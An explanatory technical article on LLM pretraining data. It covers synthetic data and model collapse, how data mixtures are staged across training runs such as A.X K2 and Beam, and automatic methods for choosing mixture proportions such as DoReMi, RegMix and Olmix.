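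They showed why with a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is proportional to *n*. If the data accumulates, the original data and earlier generations dilute each new error, and generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much as the first:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

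The total error therefore stays below 1.65 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow. Making the synthetic dataset larger each time is not enough alone to limit the total error, because generation *i* then adds 1/*i* of the first generation's error, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

The experiment was limited to models with at most 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the researchers did not test whether rare human text would be lost. In a similar experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

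Later work has supported both sides. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in 2024 that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues report that share as 1%, while the review *Context Collapse* (2026) reports it as 0.1%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that models trained on accumulated data can end up worse than models trained only on real data, even if they do not collapse. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), several earlier studies found that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse.

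Other researchers have narrowed the conditions for collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple model when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other, and finds that a model can avoid collapse even if all its data is synthetic, provided that the models supplying it have stable sources. This resembles rephrasing, where the generator has learned from human text and is also given a human-written page to work from.

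*Position* (2025) estimates how long total collapse would take. In a simple model where each generation draws *D* samples from *N* equally likely outcomes, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to *D* × log *N*. With a billion documents and a million kinds of content, this is roughly 14 billion generations. Total collapse is therefore not a practical concern, but rare facts could disappear much sooner.

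Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, but under more realistic conditions. Mixing rewritten text with web text caused no damage at any scale they tried, which is evidence against the claim that any synthetic data is harmful. They thought the poor results for textbooks fitted the theory of collapse, but this evidence is weak because the mixture with one-third textbooks improved relative to web text as the amount of data grew.

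Developers mostly add synthetic data to human-written text rather than replacing that text. Even Phi-4's developers kept web pages, books and papers in the mixture, and most of Trinity's synthetic text is based on human-written text. The risk would grow if developers could no longer find enough text clearly written by people. Unlabelled rewrites in public datasets make this harder to monitor.

### Weak recall, copied errors and dependence on the generator

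The Phi models show a more immediate drawback of training only on synthetic data, which is poorer knowledge of facts. Microsoft trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data. Compared with the earlier Phi-3 model of similar size, it scored 12.1 points higher on the programming test HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Replacing half of the data with rewritten web pages reduced the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also saw more invented facts in models trained only on synthetic data.

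Microsoft therefore kept some web text in Phi-4's training data, even though two mixtures with more synthetic data scored slightly better on average in shorter training runs. The base model of Phi-4 scored 8.9 points higher than Phi-3 on MATH and 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. After post-training, Phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, another factual test, compared with 7.6% for Phi-3 and 39.4% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Small models can store fewer facts, and post-training that discourages guessing could also have lowered Phi-4's score, so the training data is only part of the explanation.

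The pattern makes sense because exercises and textbooks repeat a subject's main ideas many times, while a trivia question may depend on a detail found on only a few web pages. Rewriting those pages can preserve the detail, which would explain why rewritten pages helped.

Abdin and colleagues found that small mistakes in the source text could badly damage the documents generated from it, so they put a lot of work into cleaning the sources. A generator can also add its own mistakes, and a developer who makes several versions of the same page may repeat all of these errors. *RePro* (2025) describes two cautious alternatives, ProX and RefineX, which limit changes to a fixed set of operations such as deleting or standardising text. These limits lower the risk of invented facts, but they also prevent the methods from turning a page into a lesson or an exercise.

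Synthetic text also reflects the habits of the model that generates it. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while only 68% of the outputs from Hugging Face's SmolLM2 had complete solutions. Yet training on SmolLM2's text gave better results. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. The researchers concluded that variety mattered more than a consistent format. SmolLM2's post-training had also included rewriting tasks, which may have helped.

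Developers who rely on another company's model may also face legal limits. Upstage used only its own model and other openly available ones, partly to comply with model licences. It is less clear that the generator limits the quality of the model trained on its output. According to Abdin and colleagues, earlier Phi models mostly reproduced GPT-4's abilities, but Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on MATH (80.4% to 74.6%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%). Phi-4 also did well on a mathematics competition held after Microsoft had collected the training data, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation. Selecting the best of several answers can produce training data that is better than the generator's usual output.

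A generator's test scores poorly predict how useful its text is for training. DatologyAI found that better models did not reliably write better training data, so developers have to compare generators by training models on their output.

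## How the mixture changes during a training run

Developers of recent models usually change the proportions of web text, code and synthetic data during training. They typically start with a broad mixture, mostly web text, and use much of their best code, mathematics and worked problems later. A short late stage of this kind is called mid-training. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that variety matters most early in a run and quality matters most late. Its corpus has stages of about 14, 6 and 2 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code in the mixture at each stage. Experiments mostly support this order, but the benefit depends on the learning rate, and choosing the right data seems to matter more than ordering it.

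### Why developers save some data for later

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Developers raise it quickly at the start of a run and then lower it. With a cosine schedule, it falls gradually through almost the whole run. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it stays at its maximum for most of the run and then falls fairly quickly. The loss drops sharply during this final stage, because smaller steps reduce the random effect of individual batches.

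Late data has an advantage because the model has less time to forget it. But when the learning rate is close to zero, the model hardly learns from new data at all. A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. At each step, AdamW, the most common training algorithm, shrinks the parameters slightly through weight decay and adds an update proportional to the learning rate. Later steps shrink that update again, so by the last step, *T*:

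weight of step *t* in the final model = η(*t*) × [1 − λη(*t*+1)] × … × [1 − λη(*T*)]

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If the learning rate is constant, the last step has the most weight. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the most influential steps come earlier, about 68% of the way through a run with a peak learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps. A step with 5% of that run left has only about a quarter as much weight as those steps. The calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores that later data can also push the parameters in a different direction.

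*Straight to Zero* (2025) found a similar pattern in real models by measuring each finished model's loss on its own training batches, in the original order. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak had strongly overfitted to the last batches. Models whose rate fell to zero had their lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end. The paper concludes that putting the best data at the very end of a schedule that falls to zero, as Meta did for Llama 3, may be a mistake.

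*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this more directly by training several models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The best place for the data was the part of the run whose batches a finished model had the lowest loss on, which could be well before the end.

The most detailed experiments are in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026). The researchers trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They either saved all the mathematics for the end or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text. Mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the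 rate stayed constant.

They then varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, which included mixture-of-experts models, the best results came from keeping the rate high when the special data was introduced and lowering it only during the last 10 to 40% of that stage. This let the model learn quickly from the new data before smaller steps reduced the noise. The models were small, and the researchers compared losses rather than test scores.

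A test in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) fits this explanation. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best average score with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. With a cosine schedule, it gave a slightly lower score than leaving the mixture unchanged. The developers suspect the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

### How much the order matters

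In *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024), Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia measured the value of changing the mixture once during a run. They trained eight-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, using only a fifteenth of each source so that the models repeated the data as often as they would in a 15-trillion-token run. The table shows their best pair of mixtures. "Task data" means examples written for fine-tuning, such as instructions with answers.

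| Source | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 59% | 31% |
| Code | 20% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 24% |
| Books, papers and smaller web collections | 13% | 19% |
| Multilingual text | 5% | 3.7% |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 1% |
| Task data | None | 1.3% |

They compared this with two models trained on a single mixture. For the first, they sampled each source in proportion to its size. For the second, they used the same total amount of each source as for the two-phase model, but in random order.

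| Training | MMLU | Reasoning | GSM8K | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 49.8 | 56.5 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
| Chosen weights, random order | 56.5 | 59.7 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 51.1 |
| Chosen weights, two phases | 56.3 | 60.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

The two-phase model's average score was 1.7 points (3.4%) higher than the random-order model's. Choosing better data weights had already added 6 points, over three times the gain from ordering the data. Ordering raised the score on GSM8K, the set of mathematics word problems, by over 9 points but did not improve the score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge.

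Phase 2 worked best when it made up the last 40% of training. The average score was 50.5 when it covered the last 10%, and 52.0 when it covered half. Feng and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the decline past 40%, since a longer second phase repeats the same small sources more often. The best length therefore probably depends on how much high-quality data a developer has.

Task data had a large effect for such a small source. In runs where phase 2 covered the last 30%, increasing the task data from one epoch to eight raised the programming score from 30.6 to 37.0 and the overall average from 49.8 to 52.3. Eight epochs came to about 3.5 billion tokens, or 0.35% of the run. Some of this improvement may come from training on the test format, because task data also consists of questions and answers.

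Feng and colleagues also used the two phases for a 15-trillion-token run and a 25-billion-parameter model, and both did better than the smaller runs. But they didn't compare either with a random-order model, so it is unclear whether ordering the data helps as much at that scale. Meta's tests with Llama 3 give some reason for doubt. Further training on the GSM8K and MATH training sets while the learning rate fell clearly helped the smallest model but barely affected the largest.

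### A.X K2 from stage to stage

SK Telecom published the planned mixture for every stage of A.X K2, so we can follow one large model through a whole run. Stage 1 teaches general knowledge, and stage 2 concentrates on harder material. Stage 3 extends the length of text the model can handle, first to 32,000 tokens (3A) and then to 128,000 (3B), before adapting the model to a more efficient attention method (3C). The last column uses the run-level formula given earlier and assumes the developers sampled each stage as planned.

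| Category | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3A | Stages 3B and 3C | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.22 trillion | 0.14 trillion | 8.16 trillion |
| Web | 69.91% | 25.81% | 12.43% | 10.49% | 59.8% |
| Academic papers | 16.69% | 14.62% | 7.04% | 5.94% | 15.9% |
| Code | 8.56% | 18.83% | 9.07% | 7.65% | 10.3% |
| Instruction | 3.45% | 22.49% | 10.83% | 9.14% | 7.0% |
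| Reasoning | Not listed | 3.06% | 26.33% | 22.22% | 1.6% |
| Agent | Not listed | Not listed | 15.14% | 25.55% | 0.8% |
| Long documents | Not listed | Not listed | 11.85% | 12.82% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 1.39% | 15.17% | 7.32% | 6.18% | 4.0% |

Web text falls to about a tenth of the mixture by the end but still makes up about 60% of the tokens in the whole run, because stage 1 is so long. Agent data is the largest category in the final stages but less than 1% of the whole run, which is still about 69 billion tokens.

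The selection of web text also changes between stages. SK Telecom had about 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text and used 3.68 trillion unique tokens in stage 1, but only 0.22 trillion in stage 2. In stage 1, a classifier scored pages for educational value, and the developers set a separate threshold for each of 26 everyday subjects, such as health or sport. In stage 2, they also scored difficulty, sorted the pages into 14 academic and professional fields, and raised the thresholds. They relaxed the thresholds for fields that depend on rare knowledge, so that the filter would not remove too much of it.

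In stage 3, the shares of web text, papers, code and instruction data all fall to 48% of their stage 2 levels, so the drop in code's share doesn't necessarily mean code became less important. The developers seem to have kept the stage 2 mixture for about half of stage 3A and filled the rest with reasoning, agent and long-document data. Some of the new data is also code, since the long-context stages include whole repositories.

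In SK Telecom's other table, which sorts the data by language, code fell from 8.29% of the data in stage 1 to 7.35% in stage 2 and made up only 7.9% of the whole run. The extra code in stage 2 was therefore probably in explanations and exercises rather than program files.

The learning rate stays at its maximum throughout stage 1 and starts to fall at the beginning of stage 2. It has fallen to a tenth of the maximum by the final stages, when agent data has its largest share. The small-scale experiments in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* suggest that starting the decline later in stage 2 might have worked better, but nobody has published a test of this on a model of this size.

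### The comparison with A.X K1

SK Telecom's previous model had a less web-heavy first stage and far more code.

| | Stage 1 (7 trillion tokens) | Stage 2 (1.66 trillion) | Stage 3 (0.6 trillion) | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 53.41% | 39.79% | 33.32% | 49.7% |
| Code | 17.13% | 29.42% | 25.50% | 19.9% |

Between SK Telecom's previous model and A.X K2, the web share of the training run rose by 10 percentage points and the code share fell by almost half, even though the company designed A.X K2 for agents and says it substantially increased the agent and software-engineering data.

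The rise in web text may be partly due to labelling. Encyclopedias make up 14.84% of A.X K1's first stage, or about 1 trillion tokens. Real encyclopedias contain far less text than this. Feng and colleagues, for example, had 16.7 billion tokens of wiki data. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* says the developers rewrote Korean web pages in formats such as Wikipedia articles and questions and answers. Much of the encyclopedia category is therefore probably rephrased web text. Questions and answers make up another 13.04%. Counting both categories as web text would raise the web share of A.X K1's first stage to 81%, higher than A.X K2's.

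The fall in code, from about 1.8 trillion tokens to 0.8 trillion, is harder to explain this way. Some programming material may now be in the agent and long-document categories, but together these contain only about 0.11 trillion tokens. SK Telecom seems to have replaced a large amount of general code with a small amount of data much closer to its target tasks. A.X K2 outperformed A.X K1 by over 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, despite training on fewer tokens. But it is also a larger model with a different architecture and post-training, so the data can explain only part of the improvement.

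### Beam's mid-training

Reflection used a full cosine schedule for Beam, and the learning rate had fallen to a thousandth of its peak by the end of the 23.8-trillion-token pre-training run. For mid-training, the company raised the rate back up to 5% of the peak, a level it chose after tests to balance learning the new material against forgetting the old.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the first mid-training stage used 850 billion tokens, of which 15% were general knowledge, 30% STEM and 45% coding. The remaining 10% was presumably the pre-training data that Reflection kept to preserve the model's existing knowledge. A second stage of 100 billion tokens extended the context length to 512,000 tokens. Its mixture was 50% naturally long documents, such as books and repositories, 15% synthetic questions and instructions about long texts, and 35% data from earlier stages. Reflection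 chose this mixture as a compromise, because it found that mixtures that improved performance on long texts often made the model worse at other tasks.

Coding's 45% share of the first stage comes to about 380 billion tokens, while Beam had already trained on 8.4 trillion tokens of code. Mid-training therefore adds less than half a percentage point to code's share of the whole run, but the kind of code changes from mostly finished source files to problems and the steps needed to solve them.

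Reflection produced much of this material by having models transform real documents:

- **Software engineering:** The pipeline turns a saved change in a GitHub repository into a written request, and supplies the relevant files and the change itself as the answer. In other examples, it removes a working feature and adds a specification for rebuilding it.
- **Terminal use:** Each task has an instruction, a set of files, a reference solution and a hidden test. Reflection kept a task only if the test failed when nothing had been done and passed after the reference solution had run.
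- **Science:** The pipeline takes a derivation from a paper, supplies the background and withholds the result, so that solving the problem means working through steps the paper may have skipped.

The developers also measured how often a version of Beam could solve some problems with a computable answer, and selected those near the limit of its ability. This kind of selection is common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns little from tasks it always or never solves.

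Mid-training can also repair particular weaknesses. Steerling-8B, a model designed to be easier to interpret, was furthest behind comparable models in mathematics and code. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the model's developers tried several mixtures for a mid-training run of 150 billion tokens. They chose the one that added code to a broad mixture because it was the only one that improved every benchmark.

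### Gradual changes and other staged recipes

A mixture can also change gradually. For *Motif 3*, the developers kept the share of each category constant for an initial period and then moved it towards a target:

share at step *t* = starting share + (target share − starting share) × progress

Progress goes from 0 to 1, either linearly or along a cosine curve. General text dominates at the start, and the shares of STEM, mathematics, code and synthetic questions grow later. The number of datasets grows from 19 to 57. The company did not publish the starting or target shares, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of each category the model was trained on.

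A gradual change has to begin earlier than a sudden one to use the same amount of data. If a developer has enough mathematics to fill the last 10% of a run, a steady increase from zero to 100% mathematics would have to start with 20% of the run left. The model then trains on some of the mathematics while the learning rate is higher, but also has more time to forget it.

Other developers use fixed stages. Hugging Face reduced the share of web text over SmolLM3's three stages and added more code and mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI followed Olmo 3's long first stage with a short one focused on mathematics, code and question answering, then another for long documents. Nvidia trains its Nemotron 3 models first on a mixture that favours variety, then on one that favours quality.

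The later stages vary greatly in length across these recipes. They make up about 36% of the corpus in *Decouple Searching from Training*, 24% of A.X K1's run, 22% of A.X K2's and 4% of Beam's. Beam's first mixture already had as much code as some developers reach only in their final stages, which may be one reason its mid-training was so short.

### What counts as a base model

Developers once used mostly ordinary documents for pre-training and kept instructions, worked solutions and records of agents at work mostly for post-training. These three kinds of data are now common in pre-training too. Motif 3's corpus, for example, includes a public Nvidia dataset of fine-tuning examples.

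Pre-training can include more instruction and agent data than post-training. Based on the planned shares of its data mixture, A.X K2 was trained on about 570 billion tokens of instruction data during pre-training, compared with about 61 billion in the dataset for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example responses. It was also trained on about 69 billion tokens of agent data during pre-training, compared with 17 billion in the fine-tuning dataset. These figures don't include the responses that A.X K2 generated itself during later reinforcement learning.

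Developers also disagree about whether to count mid-training as pre-training, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as an intermediate stage between pre-training and post-training. The boundary between mid-training and post-training can be unclear too. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed mid-training data, 0.5% on average, into reinforcement learning to help the model retain what it had learned. Stopping the mixing halfway through reinforcement learning gave better final coding accuracy than continuing it to the end, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

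In practice, "base model" now means whatever model the developer has before post-training, though the term used to imply a model that had learned almost entirely from ordinary text. SK Telecom produced the A.X K2 base model by averaging six versions from the end of the final stage, when about a quarter of the mixture was agent data. A model like this may answer questions and follow instructions quite well without post-training.

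Including benchmark training problems in mid-training data makes it harder to compare base models by their test scores. The mid-training data in *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes the training problems for GSM8K, MATH and the reading test DROP, and the researchers evaluated their models on all three. They removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question and gave their comparison models the same data, so the comparison within the paper is fair. But another developer's base model might never have been trained on these kinds of problems. A higher score could then reflect this training more than a better architecture or better general data.

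It also affects research on what models learn from ordinary text alone. For A.X K2, the most suitable version would be the one from the end of stage 1, about 1.8 trillion tokens before the finished base model. Even that version had already been trained on about 220 billion tokens of instruction data, more than three times the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

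## How developers choose the proportions

Developers used to set the shares of a mixture by judgement and a few comparisons. Many now train hundreds or thousands of small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict the best mixture for a large model. These searches can clearly beat sampling each source in proportion to its size, but researchers disagree about whether they beat other simple choices, and a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one. The result depends heavily on what the developer wants to improve. In 2026 Microsoft searched for a mixture that would improve performance mainly on code, science and mathematics, and the result was 54.6% code.

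### Hand-set weights and tests of single sources

Hand-set weights can work well. The single mixture that Feng and colleagues chose for Nvidia, for example, clearly beat sampling in proportion to size.

Judgement is less reliable when a model needs several skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* trained 96 models on random mixtures and ranked other mixtures against them. A hand-set mixture ranked 5th for programming and 28th for mathematics, but 94th for general language tasks. Giving every dataset an equal share produced a better average rank, 37 compared with 42 for the hand-set mixture.

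Developers can run a single-source ablation to find out what one source contributes. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the team raises the source to 50% of the mixture, trains a model from scratch and measures its loss on a range of held-out texts. This shows which skills the source helps with, but not how much of it to use. For example, two collections of physics papers might each look useful when tested alone but add little to each other. A small collection can also look better than it should, because a short test run does not repeat it as a full run would.

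Microsoft therefore also tests each source within the full mixture, using models of several sizes. For these tests, it uses only part of each source so that the small models repeat the data about as often as the final model would.

The shares must also add up to 100%, so developers cannot raise one without lowering another. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that statisticians have long had methods for experiments in which only the proportions of the ingredients vary. Most automatic methods for choosing training data work in a similar way.

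### DoReMi: more weight where the model lags

Xie, Pham and colleagues, in *DoReMi*, proposed one of the first automatic methods in 2023. It uses no test tasks, only the losses on the training sources:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. For each source, keep calculating the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text.
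3. After each training step, raise the weights of the sources with the highest excess loss.
4. Average the weights over the whole proxy run, and use the result to train the large model.

The rule for the third step is:

new weight of source *i* = old weight of *i* × e^(η × excess loss of *i*) / sum of the same product over all sources

Here η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose two sources each have a weight of 50%, their excess losses are 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 1. The first source's weight rises to 55% and the second's falls to 45%.

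Some text is hard for any model to predict. Subtracting the reference loss corrects for this, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with a smaller model. A high excess loss therefore suggests that the proxy could still improve.

As the proxy is trained to lower its loss, the method keeps shifting weight towards the sources where the proxy lags most. This protects against neglecting any one source, but a developer who cares mostly about programming cannot express that preference directly. The method also needs one long proxy run, which cannot be split into short parallel runs.

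### RegMix: predicting the best mixture from small runs

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *REGMIX*, replaced the long run with hundreds of very short ones. In their main experiment, they mixed 17 sources from the Pile as follows:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures and trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each. They centred the random draws on the sizes of the sources, so that a tiny source would rarely get a share too large to supply in a real run.
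2. They measured each model's loss on held-out Common Crawl pages.
3. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts this loss from the 17 shares.
4. They used the regression to predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, and averaged the best 100.

The simplest regression gives each source a fixed effect:

predicted loss = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × share of source 1 + … + *b*₁₇ × share of source 17

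A linear regression cannot represent data sources that help only in combination, or that help less as their share grows. LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, gave better predictions. It can predict the loss for a million mixtures in under ten seconds on an ordinary processor, so nearly all the compute goes into training the 512 small models. Together, those training runs needed only about 2% as much compute as training a single model with one billion parameters on 25 billion tokens.

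Liu and colleagues checked the predictions by training 64 models of that larger size. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with LightGBM and 0.88 with the simple formula, where 1 is a perfect match. The method matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute. For a given budget, training more small models worked better than training each one beyond about 250 million tokens.

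### Data mixing laws

A data mixing law is a formula with a fixed shape that relates the shares to the loss. For *M* sources, a common form is:

loss on text of type *i* = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ × e^(*t*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *t*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + … + *t*ᵢ_M *r*_M)

The shares are *r*₁ to *r*_M. The constant *c*ᵢ is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and *k*ᵢ sets the size of the rest. Each *t*ᵢⱼ measures how source *j* affects the loss on text of type *i*, and a negative value means more of the source lowers that loss. Developers estimate these constants from small training runs.

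In an invented example with two sources, code and web text, the formula for the loss on code has *c* = 1, *k* = 2, and *t* = −2 for code and −0.2 for web text. Raising code's share from 10% to 40% lowers the loss from 2.37 to 1.80, but raising it another 30 points, to 70%, lowers the loss only to 1.46. The formula therefore includes diminishing returns, unlike the simple regression.

The constants apply to one model size and one amount of training. To use the law for a large model, researchers usually fit the effect of the mixture on small models and estimate the effect of scale separately. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) criticises this separation because the best shares can change with model size.

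### DeMix and Olmix: doing fewer training runs

Very small models take little compute to train, but they cannot solve the mathematics and programming problems that many developers care about. *Decouple Searching from Training* presents DeMix, a way to use larger models without training one for every mixture.

The researchers first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of general text. From this starting point they trained seven component models, each on one candidate dataset mixed half and half with general text. They then imitated a model trained on any mixture by averaging the components' parameters:

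merged model = sum over datasets *i* of (share of *i* × parameters of component *i*)

This works because the further training changed the parameters by only about 10%, and small changes from different datasets roughly add up. Once the components exist, testing another mixture requires only averaging them and running the benchmarks. The researchers tested 64 mixtures, used a regression to pick 32 promising ones, and repeated this with 16 more. This round-by-round search comes from NVIDIA's *CLIMB*, a method that first sorts text into groups by content.

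The merged models took about 210 billion training tokens, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of models trained on the mixtures. Ordinary small runs reached only 0.53 with a similar number of tokens and needed 1,344 billion to do as well as merging. But among the best quarter of mixtures, the correlation for merging fell to 0.59, and on general language tasks it was zero. The method seems good at rejecting poor mixtures but much less good at choosing between the best ones.

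Olmix addresses the more practical problem of datasets that keep changing while developers prepare a run. Repeating the whole search after each change takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues reuse the parts of the old mixture that the change did not affect.

Suppose the old mixture was 20% science, 10% politics, 20% literature and 50% code, and the developers split the code into Python and other languages. They keep the first three sources in their old ratio of 2:1:2 and treat them as a single source, so they search over only three shares. If the search gives 60% to the combined source, 25% to Python and 15% to other code, the 60% divides into 24% science, 12% politics and 24% literature.

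Over five such updates, this method matched a full search after every change with 74% less compute. It works badly if a new dataset teaches the same skill as one whose ratio is frozen. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, first author Mayee Chen gave the example of adding a new code collection to a mixture that already contained web pages about software. The new collection should have taken over part of those pages' share, but the frozen ratios prevented this. Including the software pages in the new search solved the problem.

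### Marin's Datakit

Marin used the regression approach on an unusually large scale in 2026. Its system, Datakit, started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). A few developers of open models and datasets, including the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia and Hugging Face, had produced most of this text.

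Many of the datasets overlap because they come from the same crawls. Removing duplicates across the whole collection cut 2.13 trillion tokens. Datakit then removed another 13.66 billion tokens by dropping every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which left about 23.1 trillion.

Next, the system sorted the documents by content, regardless of their source dataset. One model assigned each document to one of 40 topics and another to one of five quality bands, making 200 groups. The quality thresholds differed for code, prose and mathematics. Developers now need such sorting because so much text comes from Common Crawl. *Organize the Web* (2025) explains that a dataset built from a single crawl has no ready-made categories to mix.

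Marin then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different weights for the 200 groups, and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights. Weighting each group separately gives developers finer control than setting a single share for web text, because they can repeat the best pages on a topic several times while using few of the worst.

There were about five runs per group, which is fairly few for so many groups. RegMix used 30 per source. However, the Olmix experiments suggest that three per group may be enough with a suitable formula. Each group can combine text from many datasets, so the weights do not translate directly into shares of web text and code like those for Marin's earlier model.

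Predicting benchmark scores also avoids a problem with comparing mixtures by training loss, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the models' capability. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, notes that another Marin model, Snowball, had a lower training loss partly because its data contained more code, which is easier to predict.

On 5 November 2026, Marin finished pre-training its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. The data included scientific, coding and agentic text (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Dial records an update to the mixture during the run and a separate mixture for a second phase, so the developers were still choosing weights after training began.

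### When small models point to the wrong mixture

RegMix and most similar methods assume that if one mixture beats another for small models, it will also beat it for large ones. Liu and colleagues call this assumption rank invariance, and their results support it for models of up to 1 billion parameters. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mid-training mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned mixture when used for a 16-billion-parameter model.

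The smallest models may be too small to rank mixtures reliably. Chen and colleagues found that models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in much the same order as billion-parameter models, and they chose 30-million-parameter models for Olmix. RegMix had used models with only 1 million parameters. The two results may differ because RegMix predicted the loss on web pages, while the Olmix tests also covered mathematics, code and question answering.

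Small training runs failed to predict which of two Microsoft AI mixtures would do better at much larger scale. The mixtures were made for an earlier generation of the company's models. One was about 50% code, and the other had far more STEM text. In the small runs, the STEM mixture gave a lower loss on held-out STEM text. Microsoft AI then trained one model on each mixture, each with 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens. The STEM mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through, even on STEM text.

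The developers traced this to two high-quality STEM sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the STEM mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. These sources probably helped smaller models quickly but gave a larger model little new to learn from over a long run. Microsoft did not test this explanation by repeating the run without them.

The best mix can also depend on model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* found that the best share of knowledge-rich text grew with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell. Larger models can store more facts, so they may gain more from knowledge-rich text. If this pattern holds generally, developers who tested only small models would choose too much code and mathematics for a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically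 studied when results from small models carry over to large ones.

Repetition is another source of error when developers use small runs to choose proportions. If mathematics makes up 50% of the mixture, a run of 1 billion tokens uses only 0.5 billion tokens of it. A run of 30 trillion would use 15 trillion, or 50 passes over a collection of 300 billion. Developers can't see the effect of this repetition in the small run unless they shrink the collection too.

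They can also limit repetition directly by having the search reject any mixture that uses a source more than a set number of times. In the Olmix experiments, the recommended share of web pages about software development rose from under 10% with a limit of two passes to around 35% with no limit. Two developers with the same data and tests could therefore choose very different shares just because they set different limits.

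### Whether the searches beat simple choices

The choice of mixture affects performance. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with one billion parameters each on different mixtures, and the models' average scores on 13 tests ranged from 43.7 to 47.9. Automatic methods may not reliably find the better mixtures, however. *AIOLI* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods and found that none consistently beat simple stratified sampling, which gives every group of data an equal share.

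*Decouple Searching from Training* also reports mixed results for RegMix. When RegMix used 112 small runs of 2 billion tokens each, its mixture had an average rank of 38, slightly worse than 36.7 for equal shares. Using the same budget for 28 longer runs improved the rank to 35. The paper reports better results for DeMix, but DeMix's developers designed the comparison.

The 12% improvement for Olmix is consistent with these findings, because it was measured against sampling in proportion to size. Proportional sampling is easy to beat when a huge web crawl is combined with small collections of code and mathematics, because the small collections get almost no weight. Equal shares are harder to beat if there are only a few well-chosen groups. They would make less sense for Marin's 200 groups, where the worst pages on a topic would get as much weight as the best.

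### How the target determines the mixture

The result of a search for the best mixture depends on the measure it optimizes. Microsoft trained 183 models of three sizes on 61 mixtures and compared their losses on web pages and on code. Among the best mixtures, those with lower loss on code always had higher loss on web pages. Experiments alone can't determine which of these mixtures is best, because that depends on how much each kind of text matters to the developer.

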